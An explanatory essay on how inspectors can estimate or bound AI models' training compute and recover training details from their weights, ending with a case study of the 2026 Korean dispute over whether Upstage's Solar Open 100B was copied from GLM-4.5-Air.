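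Better methods also lower the bound over time. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A developer whose methods were ten months ahead of public methods would need less than a quarter of the compute outsiders expected, which is about the difference between Nesov's two estimates. Nesov also guesses that methods new in 2026 could cut the compute for a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 from 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

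An inspector can get a tighter lower bound on an old model's training compute by considering only the training methods available when it was made. For a model from 2026, the methods available in 2028 will give a valid lower bound, but a needlessly low one, because the developer couldn't have used them. The methods of 2026 would give a higher bound, if the inspector could find out what they were.

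Ability is also a poor guide to how a developer divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.902 to 0.904), yet 机器之心 lists scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 for them on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Ranking the pretraining of these models by their scores would therefore wrongly put o3 above GPT-4.5.

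*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model will be capable of, but not the most. An inspector has to reason from ability back to pretraining, so ability gives an upper bound on how good the pretraining was, not a lower one. If good pretraining guarantees a certain ability, then a weak model can't have had very good pretraining, but a strong model may owe its strength to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so ability can still set a lower bound on total training compute.

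No feature of a finished model sets an upper limit on the compute used to train it. A developer can use poor data, make the updates too small to matter or keep training long after the model has stopped improving, and the result may be no different from a model that used much less compute. An upper limit has to come from evidence outside the model. For example, 50,000 H100s can't perform more than about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, even in FP8 and at their full rated speed.

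The lower bound on a training run's compute doesn't hold when a developer reuses earlier models. Nesov thinks Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 by continuing to train an earlier model, with the larger Mythos 5 as its teacher. If so, the last stage of training could have used little compute, because most of the compute behind the model's abilities went into the earlier model and the teacher.

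### Logical depth

A lower bound that didn't depend on what outsiders know about training would have to hold for every possible method, including undiscovered ones. Charles Bennett defined a quantity of this kind in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). The logical depth of a file is roughly the shortest time a computer could take to produce it without a large part of the answer built into the program.

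The last condition is necessary because a program can always contain the finished file and simply print it. Bennett therefore ignores any program that a much shorter program could generate. Consider a huge table that lists the best move for every chess position with up to six pieces. A program that contains the table prints it quickly, but a far shorter program could work out the table from the rules of chess, so the quick program doesn't count. The short program takes a long time, which makes the table deep. A long record of coin flips is shallow, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can produce it, and the program that simply prints it does count. In symbols, the depth of a file x is

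D(x) = the smallest T(p) among all programs p that print x and for which |p| − |p*| < s

T(p) is the running time of program p, |p| is its length in bits, and p* is the shortest program that prints p. The number s sets how many bits of the answer Bennett allows to be built into the program. Raising s can lower the depth but never increase it.

By Bennett's definition, a model's weights might be shallow even though training them took a lot of computing. The 8 billion weights of Qwen3-8B take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its 36 trillion training tokens would take up thousands of gigabytes even after compression. A program that contained the text and repeated the training would therefore be much longer than one that contained only the weights. Depth becomes a sensible measure only if the training text doesn't count toward the program's length, which a relative version of the definition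 allows. For an inspector with the weights, the true lower bound on training compute would then be the weights' depth given the text. For an inspector who could only question the model, it would be the smallest such depth among all functionally equivalent models.

No algorithm can compute depth for every file. It would have to identify p*, which requires knowing what every shorter program prints. Some of those programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Researchers can find a shorter program, but they usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. They could in principle confirm that a file is deeper than some number of steps t by finding a much shorter version of every program that prints it within t steps. But there are about 10³⁰ candidate programs even for t = 100, and training a large model takes more than 10²⁴ operations.

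Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow file into a deep one. Copying or slightly changing a deep file is quick, however, so depth can give a lower bound on the compute used for a model's whole lineage, but not for its last training run.

### Size from memorised texts

Outsiders have been more successful at estimating a model's size than its training compute. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates how many parameters a model has from how well it has memorised famous texts. *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible appear in practically every large collection of training text, often many times, and a larger model can memorise more of them.

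Nikolić chose 37 such texts and took 100 random fragments from each at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens. Each model had to give the word that followed each fragment. Nikolić worded each question in five ways and counted the answer as correct if any of the five produced the right word. Nikolić also tested the models on fragments from four recent, obscure texts to measure how well they predicted words they had not memorised. Each model answered 123,000 prompts in total.

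This gives 444 numbers per model: the accuracy for each text and length, with and without the accuracy on obscure texts subtracted. A standard method called principal component analysis then combines them into a single score z, the weighted sum that best separates the models. On 19 open models of known size, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the relation was

size in billions of parameters = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

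Each additional point of z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. To test the formula, Nikolić left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the other 18 and estimated the size of the missing one. Every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić takes half the estimate as a lower bound. Nikolić also compares the unknown model with each model of known size, text by text, to check for a consistent advantage. When this second test indicated that one model was larger than another, the result was correct about 91% of the time. The final lower bound is the higher of the two results.

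All 19 models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters on every token. Nikolić argues that the method also gives valid lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models, because such a model can't memorise more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. In a trial on 16 mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size. It ranged from 11% of the true size, for a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, to 86%, for Microsoft's WizardLM-2.

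The formula estimated that WizardLM-2 has 302 billion parameters when it has 176 billion, so the bound held only because the estimate was halved. Sixteen successes are also limited evidence, since a method that failed for 17% of models would still succeed on all sixteen about one time in twenty.

Nikolić also tested models of unknown size and obtained lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, and 49 billion for Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest dense model available for comparison has 405 billion parameters, so the text-by-text test can't give a higher bound. The bound for Opus is half of a formula estimate of 866 billion, which is more than twice the size of any model the formula is based on.

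The method assumes that developers don't interfere with it. Training a model not to recite old books would lower the estimate, leaving the lower bound valid but less informative. Extra copies of those books in the training data would presumably raise the estimate, and could push the lower bound above the true size.

The result for Opus 4.6 doesn't help to choose between Nesov's estimates of 450 billion and 650 billion active parameters. If the model uses an eighth of its parameters on each token, those estimates imply totals of 3.6 trillion and 5.2 trillion, both far above 433 billion.

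Estimating training compute from a model's size also requires the share of its parameters that is active and the number of training tokens. The share matters because a lower bound on total parameters isn't a lower bound on active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, and Nikolić's bound for it is 111 billion. The bound is correct for total size, but using it as N in the rule C = 6ND would overstate N more than sixfold. For a model with exactly 433 billion parameters, the bound for Opus 4.6, the rule gives the following totals.

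| Share of parameters active | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| All | 60 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| One eighth | 120 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| One eighth | 60 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

The totals differ by a factor of 128 and fall on both sides of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the lowest isn't a lower bound, since a developer could activate a smaller share of the parameters or train on fewer tokens. Price and speed can help estimate the active share, but the estimate depends on a guess about utilisation.

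## Experiments that recover training details from weights

Even someone who had the file of a Claude model would not find the number of training tokens, the settings or the data recorded in it. Researchers have tried to recover some of these details from the weights. They usually train many small networks with known settings, train a second program to infer those settings from the weights, and test that program on networks not used in its training.

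### The optimiser and other settings

An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors on a batch of data into changes to the weights. The oldest kind, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses one learning rate for all weights. Newer ones such as Adam and RMSProp adjust the size of each weight's change separately.

For *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 image-recognition networks, each with between 20,000 and 390,000 weights. They picked each network's settings at random from five image collections, three optimisers, four batch sizes, four activation functions and four ways of choosing the starting weights. They discarded the networks that failed to learn.

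One experiment compared two kinds of classifier on 3,000 of the networks, all with the same architecture and 92,868 weights each. The simpler kind used 480 summary numbers, such as the average, the spread and several percentiles of the weights in each layer. The other was a neural network that took in all the weights directly. Except for the batch size, the neural network identified every setting tested with fairly high accuracy. The simpler classifier was nearly as accurate for the optimiser, the activation function and the image collection, which guessing would get right a third, a quarter and a fifth of the time, respectively.

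For the other 13,000 networks, which had varied architectures, the classifier received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the file, about 5% of an average network. It still did better than guessing on most settings, and did best on how the starting weights had been chosen. The simpler classifier had recognised the optimiser mostly from the biases, the constants added in each unit. But in a preliminary set of networks, removing the biases made no significant difference to the neural classifiers, so the traces of the settings are not confined to the biases.

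### How settings shape the weights

Part of the reason for such traces is simple arithmetic. With each update, the training software usually also shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction, which is called weight decay and stops the weights from growing too large. One update of a weight w is then

new w = w − ηλw − ηu

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and u is the change that the optimiser proposes. Adam rescales its proposals so that u usually has a size of around 1. If the sign of u is more or less random from one update to the next, each update adds about η² to the average of w², and the decay removes about 2ηλw². The two balance when

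w² = η / (2λ)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the typical weight settles at a size of about 0.039. Either doubling the learning rate or halving the decay would raise this to about 0.055, so an inspector who measured the weights could estimate the ratio of the two settings but not either one alone. It would also be hard to tell from the weights' size how long training lasted. At the original settings, they get most of the way to 0.039 within 50,000 updates, so they would be about the same size after 100,000 updates as after a million.

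This expectation comes from a simplified model, and developers complicate it in practice by lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test it, because they did not vary the weight decay and their classifiers only covered settings with a few fixed options.

Muon, a newer optimiser that some language model developers use, should also leave a trace. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Muon evens out the singular values of each update, so an update that would stretch one direction by 3 and another by 0.1 instead stretches both by about 1. After many such updates, the finished matrices should have more even singular values than Adam would produce. The 2020 experiments are older than Muon, so they support only the general idea that optimisers leave recognisable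 traces.

Weights that training never changes are a more direct trace. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small game-playing networks as text and asked which task each had learned. Some of the inputs were always zero, so training left the weights attached to them unchanged. In one attempt, Claude noticed that these weights still had their starting pattern, counted six inputs in use and correctly named Acrobot, a task about swinging a double pendulum. In this version of the test, Claude was right in all 7 attempts that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in all 21 that did not.

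### Privacy-protecting training

Some developers use differentially private SGD to train on sensitive data such as medical records. This method limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to every update, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. A hospital that buys such a model normally has to trust the developer's claim that it was trained this way.

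In *Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning Models' Weights?*, Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023) trained 160,000 tiny image networks, half of them with differential privacy. Half of the networks had a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the rest had four layers. The researchers summarised each layer by the average, spread, minimum, maximum and quartiles of its weights. They then used three quarters of the networks to train a program built from decision trees to detect whether a network had been trained with differential privacy. The program was right between 99.5% and 99.8% of the time on the remaining quarter, compared with 50% for guessing.

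When the researchers gave the program only the learning rate and other ordinary settings, it scored exactly 50%, which rules out that the two groups simply used different settings. Given only the networks' accuracy and loss, it was right 70% to 88% of the time, because the added noise makes networks worse at their task. The noise should also spread out the weights as it builds up over many updates, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

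The programs were much less accurate on networks with an unfamiliar architecture, which had usually also been trained on an unfamiliar image collection. Programs trained on the single-layer networks were right 71% to 85% of the time on the four-layer ones, and programs trained on the four-layer networks were right 78% to 88% of the time on the single-layer ones. That isn't accurate enough to certify that a model was trained privately. Suppose that a tenth of all models use private training and a test is right 85% of the time, both on those models and on the rest. Only 39% of the models it identifies as private would really be private.

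### The mixture of data sources

Developers rarely publish what share of their training data comes from each source, such as web pages, code or scientific papers. An inspector who has both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it can subtract one set of weights from the other to get the sum of all the changes made during fine-tuning, each of which depended on the data.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the mixture. The method first blends the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 proportions, as stand-ins for the checkpoints the developer didn't release. For each blend, it then calculates how training on each of 2,500 sample texts from known sources would change the weights. A text scores highly if the change would move the blend towards the fine-tuned model.

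If a model had only two weights, the fine-tuned model might lie in the direction (3, 4). A sports article that would change the weights by (0.6, 0.8) in training then scores (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 5 = 1, where 5 is the length of (3, 4). A business article that would change the weights by (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. The method averages the scores for each source, and a small neural network converts the averages into each source's estimated share. Huang and colleagues train this network on other fine-tuned models whose mixtures they know.

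They tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2-Small, two old language models with a little over 100 million parameters each. They used four collections of labelled text and treated each label, such as a news topic or a review rating, as a source. For each collection, they fine-tuned both models on 40 random mixtures of 5,000 texts. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over the four collections.

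| Method | BERT | GPT-2-Small |
|---|---|---|
| WARP, best version | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| WARP with the real checkpoints instead of blends | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| Membership inference (guessing whether each sample text was in the training data) | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Guessing a random mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |

An error of 0.046 means the estimated shares were wrong by an average of 4.6 percentage points. For example, if the true shares of four sources are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the estimates are 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%, the error is 0.05. Assuming 25% for each source would give an error of 0.10, about the same as WARP's average on GPT-2-Small. Most of the mixtures in the experiment were more uneven than in this example, so assuming equal shares gave a larger error there.

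WARP was less reliable than its averages suggest. On BERT, membership inference had a smaller error than WARP for two of the four collections. On GPT-2-Small, WARP's error for a collection with ten topics was 0.064, compared with 0.069 from assuming equal shares. WARP also needs the base model and samples from every source. If the developer used a source that the inspector hadn't thought of, WARP would still divide 100% of the training data among the others.

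### Approximate training data

Recovering the training texts is harder than estimating their shares. With images, a program can start from random pixels and adjust them gradually until they would have produced the observed weights. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects from existing texts instead of reconstructing the originals.

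Their program, SELECT, also needs both the base and the fine-tuned model. It uses the fine-tuned model to label a large pool of public texts, then calculates how training on each text would change the last layer of the network. It picks texts one at a time so that their combined changes point from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores worked badly, apparently because those texts were too similar. To test the selection, the researchers trained the base model on the chosen texts and measured its performance.

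One experiment used a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which contained none of the news stories. A model trained on these passages sorted 80% of the stories correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. With 14 categories instead of four, the figures were 60%, 40% and 88%.

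They also fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the texts SELECT chose gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the real data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT's texts gave 2.61 and the most predictable texts gave 2.63, so using the weights helped very little for this model.

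SELECT finds texts that affect the model in a similar way to the original training texts, but need not resemble them. On a measure of the distance in meaning between two sets of texts, the Wikipedia passages it chose scored 1.07 against the real news stories, while random passages scored 1.11. A selection made up entirely of real stories would have scored 0.685. Different sets of texts can produce the same total change in the weights. For example, a change of (3, 4) could come from one text that changes the weights by (3, 4), or from two texts that change them by (3, 0) and (0, 4).

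Results improved when the researchers added the real training data to the pool, so an inspector who already suspects a particular dataset can learn more. SELECT did slightly worse with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Morris and colleagues think the decay probably removed some of the information about the training data, but they didn't test this separately.

### The order of the training data

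Language models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than texts from earlier. A developer who recorded the order of their training data can therefore check whether another model was trained on the same texts in the same order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect in a test that requires only the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not its weights.

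The test takes a large random sample of the recorded texts and measures the probability the model assigns to each one. It subtracts the result for an unrelated model, because some texts are easier for any model to predict. It calculates the correlation r between these scores and the texts' positions in the record. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should have a correlation close to zero.

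The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them statistically significant. For a small correlation r measured over n texts, the test statistic is about r√n. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts gives a statistic of 1, and chance produces a value at least that large about one time in six. Over a million texts, the same correlation gives 10, which chance would produce less than once in 10²² tries.

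Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation with training order by chance was at most about 10⁻⁸. The order of OLMo's first pass through its data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training. Three of the fine-tuned Pythia models showed much weaker correlations, but they had also become far worse at predicting text.

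The test also found an apparent mistake in a model's documentation. EleutherAI, which made Pythia, trained some versions on a large text collection and others on a copy with the duplicates removed. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the copy without duplicates. But the model correlated with the training order of the original collection, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. This is the clearest case here of evidence from a finished model conflicting with its stated history. The finding was possible because EleutherAI had published both training orders.

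An inspector who has the weights can also look in a model's internal activity for the order in which it was trained on different data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about famous people, but the researchers replaced their names with random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They then asked the finished model about each name and recorded its internal activity. The average activity for each of the six sets lay along a line in the order of training.

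The researchers trained a simple classifier on 80% of the names from the first and last sets to predict which set an individual name came from, then tested it on the rest. It was right over 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained the model on all six sets mixed together for another 30 passes, and a newly trained classifier was still right about 63% of the time. These experiments covered only fine-tuning, and the classifier needed examples that the researchers already knew to be early or late.

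### Larger models and unknown alternatives

Most of these methods choose from a short list of possible answers. The classifiers of Eilertsen and colleagues, for example, would have to label a network trained with the optimizer Muon as Adam, RMSProp or SGD. Kundu instead asked Claude an open question about three small language models, which language each had learned. Kundu had trained one on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese written in Latin letters, then removed the parts that link the network to particular characters. The part of each model used for the test had about 7 million weights. Claude answered "English" all 15 times and was right 5 times. It did much better at finding the parts of each network that copy repeated text, and included the main one in all 15 attempts.

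Kundu was repeating an earlier study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts. The two studies used different networks and different AI models, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Either way, the reader of the weights can guess a likely answer, so an inspector could trust a correct answer only if a wrong one was possible and would have been noticed.

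Classifiers are also hard to apply to large models. Nobody could afford to train 16,000 frontier models as examples, so an inspector would have to train the classifier on small models and hope it worked on large ones. The private-training experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. Classifiers that used only summary numbers from the last layer were right 97% to 99% of the time on the architecture they had learned from, but 72% to 88% of the time on the other architecture, even with the same image collection. The training-order test avoids this problem because it needs no example networks, and it has worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

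None of the networks in these experiments was made by someone trying to mislead an inspector. The results therefore show which traces ordinary training leaves, but give little idea of how many would remain if a developer tried to remove them or fake others.

### What the details reveal about compute

An inspector who has the file still needs D, the number of training tokens, to estimate training compute from the rule C = 6ND. D is the number of updates multiplied by the number of tokens in each batch. Batch size was the setting that Eilertsen and colleagues could not predict well, and none of these studies tried to recover the number of updates. The optimiser, the activation function, the choice of starting weights and private training are all compatible with almost any amount of compute.

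The data mixture gives each source's share of the training data but not the total amount. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-Small on news stories for 9, 12 and 18 passes through the data, and WARP's error was 0.130, 0.147 and 0.124, respectively. The method works about equally well when compute doubles, which is useful for estimating the mixture, but the shares therefore reveal little about the length of training. A mixture could matter for lineage compute if it showed that a developer had used text written by another model, but the inspector would need samples of that text to look for it.

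A few traces depend on the amount of training. Eilertsen and colleagues found that traces of the starting weights fade as training goes on, fastest in the first and last layers, though they didn't try to measure a run's length this way. In the experiment with six sets of questions, training on one set for 15 passes instead of 5 moved its average further along the line. Training on a set more recently had the same effect, so its position alone can't distinguish more training from more recent training.

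The training-order test comes closest to checking a compute figure. If a developer supplies the full order of the training data and the model shows a correlation with that order within the last part of the data, then the model, or an earlier model it was derived from, very probably trained on that part. This supports the developer's token count but doesn't prove that the run used every batch in the record. The test also can't reveal training that the developer left out of the record.

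## The dispute over Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

In January 2026, two South Korean startups argued publicly about how one of them had made its model. Upstage had released the weights of Solar Open 100B for anyone to download. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, compared them with the weights of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and accused Upstage of copying and fine-tuning the Chinese model.

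### A contest with a rule about origins

Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government contest to build a national AI model, and the Ministry of Science and ICT was due to eliminate one team that month. The Korean technology news site DigitalToday reports that the ministry wanted models that reached 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones without depending on foreign technology. Each team had to build its model "from scratch", as Koreans called it, doing everything itself from design to pretraining, so a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify however well it performed. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry looked for evidence such as random starting weights and a fully traceable training process.

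The rule covers only where a model's weights came from, not how much compute its whole lineage took. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 102.6 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on about 20 trillion tokens. The 6ND approximation puts its training compute at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Upstage also generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic training text, partly with the help of other models. The compute used to make those models counts toward Solar's lineage compute, even if all of Solar's weights were randomly initialized.

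### The accusation and the reply

Ko published his analysis on 1 January. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quotes him as calling it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded project. His evidence came from the normalisation weights. At several points in a transformer, a normalisation step rescales the network's internal activity to a standard size and then multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight. Solar and GLM both have 4,096 dimensions, so each step has a list of 4,096 weights. Ko found the two models' lists very similar. News reports put the similarity at 96.8%, and Sionic AI later put it at 0.99.

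Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day at a livestreamed session in Seoul. Kim showed training logs and checkpoints and said that Upstage had trained the model for three months from random weights. In the logs, the training loss started high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose.

Kim also argued that normalisation weights are similar in all language models and make up only 0.0004% of Solar. The percentage is correct, since Solar has 48 layers with two lists of 4,096 weights each, or about 393,000 weights out of 102.6 billion. Kim then said that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, but this doesn't follow, because 0.0004% is only the share of the model that the accusation concerned. KoreaTechDesk misread it as the share of Solar's parameters that matched GLM's.

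Ko apologised on 2 or 3 January; news reports differ on the date. According to VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, he accepted that the cosine similarity of these weights could not by itself show that two models share weights. His company then published a corrected analysis.

### Why unrelated models look alike

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

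cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Most kinds of weights in a network are negative about as often as positive, so for two unrelated lists the products aᵢbᵢ largely cancel when added, and the cosine is close to 0. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and nearly all stay positive during training, so nearly all their products are positive and very little cancels, even if the lists are unrelated.

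Four weights from each of two models are enough to show the effect:

a = (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2), b = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2)

Both lists have an average of 1 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2. Knowing whether a weight in list a is high or low doesn't help predict the weight at the same position in list b. Yet the products of the paired weights add up to 4 and the squares in each list add up to 4.16, so the cosine is 4 / 4.16 = 0.96. Long lists of independent numbers with the same average and spread give about the same result, because their cosine is about 1² / (1² + 0.2²). Ko's 96.8% is close to what two unrelated lists of this kind would produce.

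The Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each list's average before calculating the cosine. The lists above become (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The products of their matching entries are 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. With 4,096 independent weights, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.016 by chance.

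### Comparison with other models

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* calculated both measures for Solar and GLM, then for pairs of models whose relationship was already known. The models in those pairs included INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently and which also has 4,096 dimensions.

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
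|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Models with no shared history can still have a high cosine similarity. Solar is closer to Microsoft's Phi than to GLM by this measure, so if a score of 0.95 proved that Solar descended from GLM, Phi's higher score would prove that Solar descended from Phi too. Ko would probably have noticed the mistake before publishing if he had included a single unrelated model in his first analysis.

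The related pair is needed because a correlation of 0.01 between Solar and GLM would be useless as evidence if parents and their descendants also scored 0.01. Sionic AI checked that GLM and INTELLECT-3 did not score perfectly just because Prime Intellect froze these weights during fine-tuning. In the first three layers, fine-tuning changed more than 90% of the normalisation weights, though only slightly. From the fourteenth layer on, it changed fewer than 10%.

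A developer who copies a model might also add or remove layers, so the tenth layer of the copy could correspond to the eighth of the original. Sionic AI therefore compared 47 layers of Solar with 47 of GLM in every combination. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers with the same number and 0.011 for all other combinations. No match between differently numbered layers stood out either.

The corrected analysis also has errors. It gives a cosine of 0.99 for one layer, but an average of 0.950 across all 47 layers with a standard deviation of 0.0012. With a standard deviation that small, no layer could be 0.04 from the average. The correlations are close to zero in every version of the figures, so these errors don't make the accusation more credible.

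### Whether Solar is independent

Refuting Ko's argument does not show that Upstage started from random weights. Sionic AI itself concluded that normalisation weights can't decide the question either way. Its comparison also included only one related pair, and INTELLECT-3, the descendant in that pair, is only lightly modified. Nobody measured how far the correlation would fall if a developer trained a copy on trillions more tokens. Reordering the dimensions throughout a network would bring the correlation close to zero at once, although there is no sign that Upstage did this. Formal lineage tests, which use much more of a model, would have been better evidence.

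The shape of the network is more informative than the normalisation weights. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's layers in place, which is why INTELLECT-3 has 46 layers, like its parent. Solar has 48 and, according to Upstage's technical report, uses experts (the parallel blocks from which a mixture-of-experts model selects a few for each token) in every layer, whereas GLM-4.5 begins with ordinary dense layers. Solar therefore can't be a simple fine-tuned copy, but it could still be a copy that someone restructured and then trained further. Developers do restructure models, and Upstage itself planned to enlarge Solar to about 200 billion parameters by adding layers.

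The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also differs. Kim said that GLM's has about 150,000 entries and Solar's 196,000, and that they share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar's. He put the usual overlap between related tokenizers at more than 70%. The percentage depends on which tokenizer is the denominator, since the same 80,000 entries are 53% of GLM's. If Upstage had kept every GLM entry and added its own, the overlap by Kim's method would have been only about 77%. The actual overlap is still well below that, and any two tokenizers built from large amounts of English and code will share many common words. This is good evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but weaker evidence about the other weights, because a developer can give an existing model a new tokenizer and retrain it.

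After withdrawing the main charge, Ko maintained that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that Zhipu AI had never published that code. Upstage had reused parts of an open-source codebase for running models, as the licence allows, and it corrected the credits. In its technical report, Upstage openly describes keeping the arrangement of experts close to the designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both companies could be right that the designs are similar, but a developer can copy a published design without copying any weights.

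The training logs are the only evidence that covers the whole run. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token, so with Solar's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, its loss should start at about ln(196,608) = 12.2. A fine-tuned copy would start much lower because it can already predict text. A restructured copy with a new tokenizer might also start high, but its loss would normally fall much faster than an untrained model's. Slow improvement across three months of checkpoints is therefore hard to explain if Upstage started from GLM.

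This depends on the logs being genuine. Upstage presented them after the accusation, and a developer who planned to cheat would have had months to prepare false ones, since the contest's rule was public from the start. If Upstage had published a short code computed from each log during training, anyone could have checked later that the logs were unchanged. Weights & Biases' *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model* says that Upstage kept its run records on the Weights & Biases platform. Records on another company's servers are harder to rewrite, but Weights & Biases sells this service and benefits from presenting it as proof. Outsiders could have learned more by loading some of the checkpoints, measuring their loss and repeating a short stretch of training.

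The government chips used for training provide a rough check on the amount of compute available. Upstage reports using 480 Nvidia B200s, with a target of three months for pretraining. At a rated speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could perform at most 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about six times what the run needed, so the stated history was feasible. But training a restructured copy on the same text would have taken just as much compute, so this check can't show which weights the training started from.

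Taken together, the evidence makes Upstage's account much more likely than Ko's.

### How the ministry judged originality

On 15 January the ministry announced that Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research had passed the first round. NC AI's scores were too low to pass. Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, scored well enough to pass, but the ministry disqualified it for lack of originality.

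At the ministry's briefing, an official said the core requirement was to initialise the weights and then form them through the team's own training, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Naver had used existing weights for its encoders, the parts of a model that convert images, video and sound into numbers the rest of the network can use. The Investor traces the vision encoder to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the two companies' encoders. The high cosine similarity correctly indicated reuse in this case. If the comparison covered ordinary weights, which are negative about as often as positive, unrelated encoders would have scored close to zero.

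The ministry didn't need this statistic because Naver had stated in its technical report that it used the weights unchanged. The official said the ministry had also verified the other teams' technical reports and found that they met the requirement. Upstage and SK Telecom were criticized for how they credited earlier work, but the experts considered this an ethical shortcoming, not grounds for failing them. KoreaTechDesk had reported that Upstage's model would undergo additional verification, but at the briefing the ministry cited only the technical reports. Checking these reports works when a team describes what it did, as Naver had, but is much less likely to catch a team that leaves out what it borrowed.

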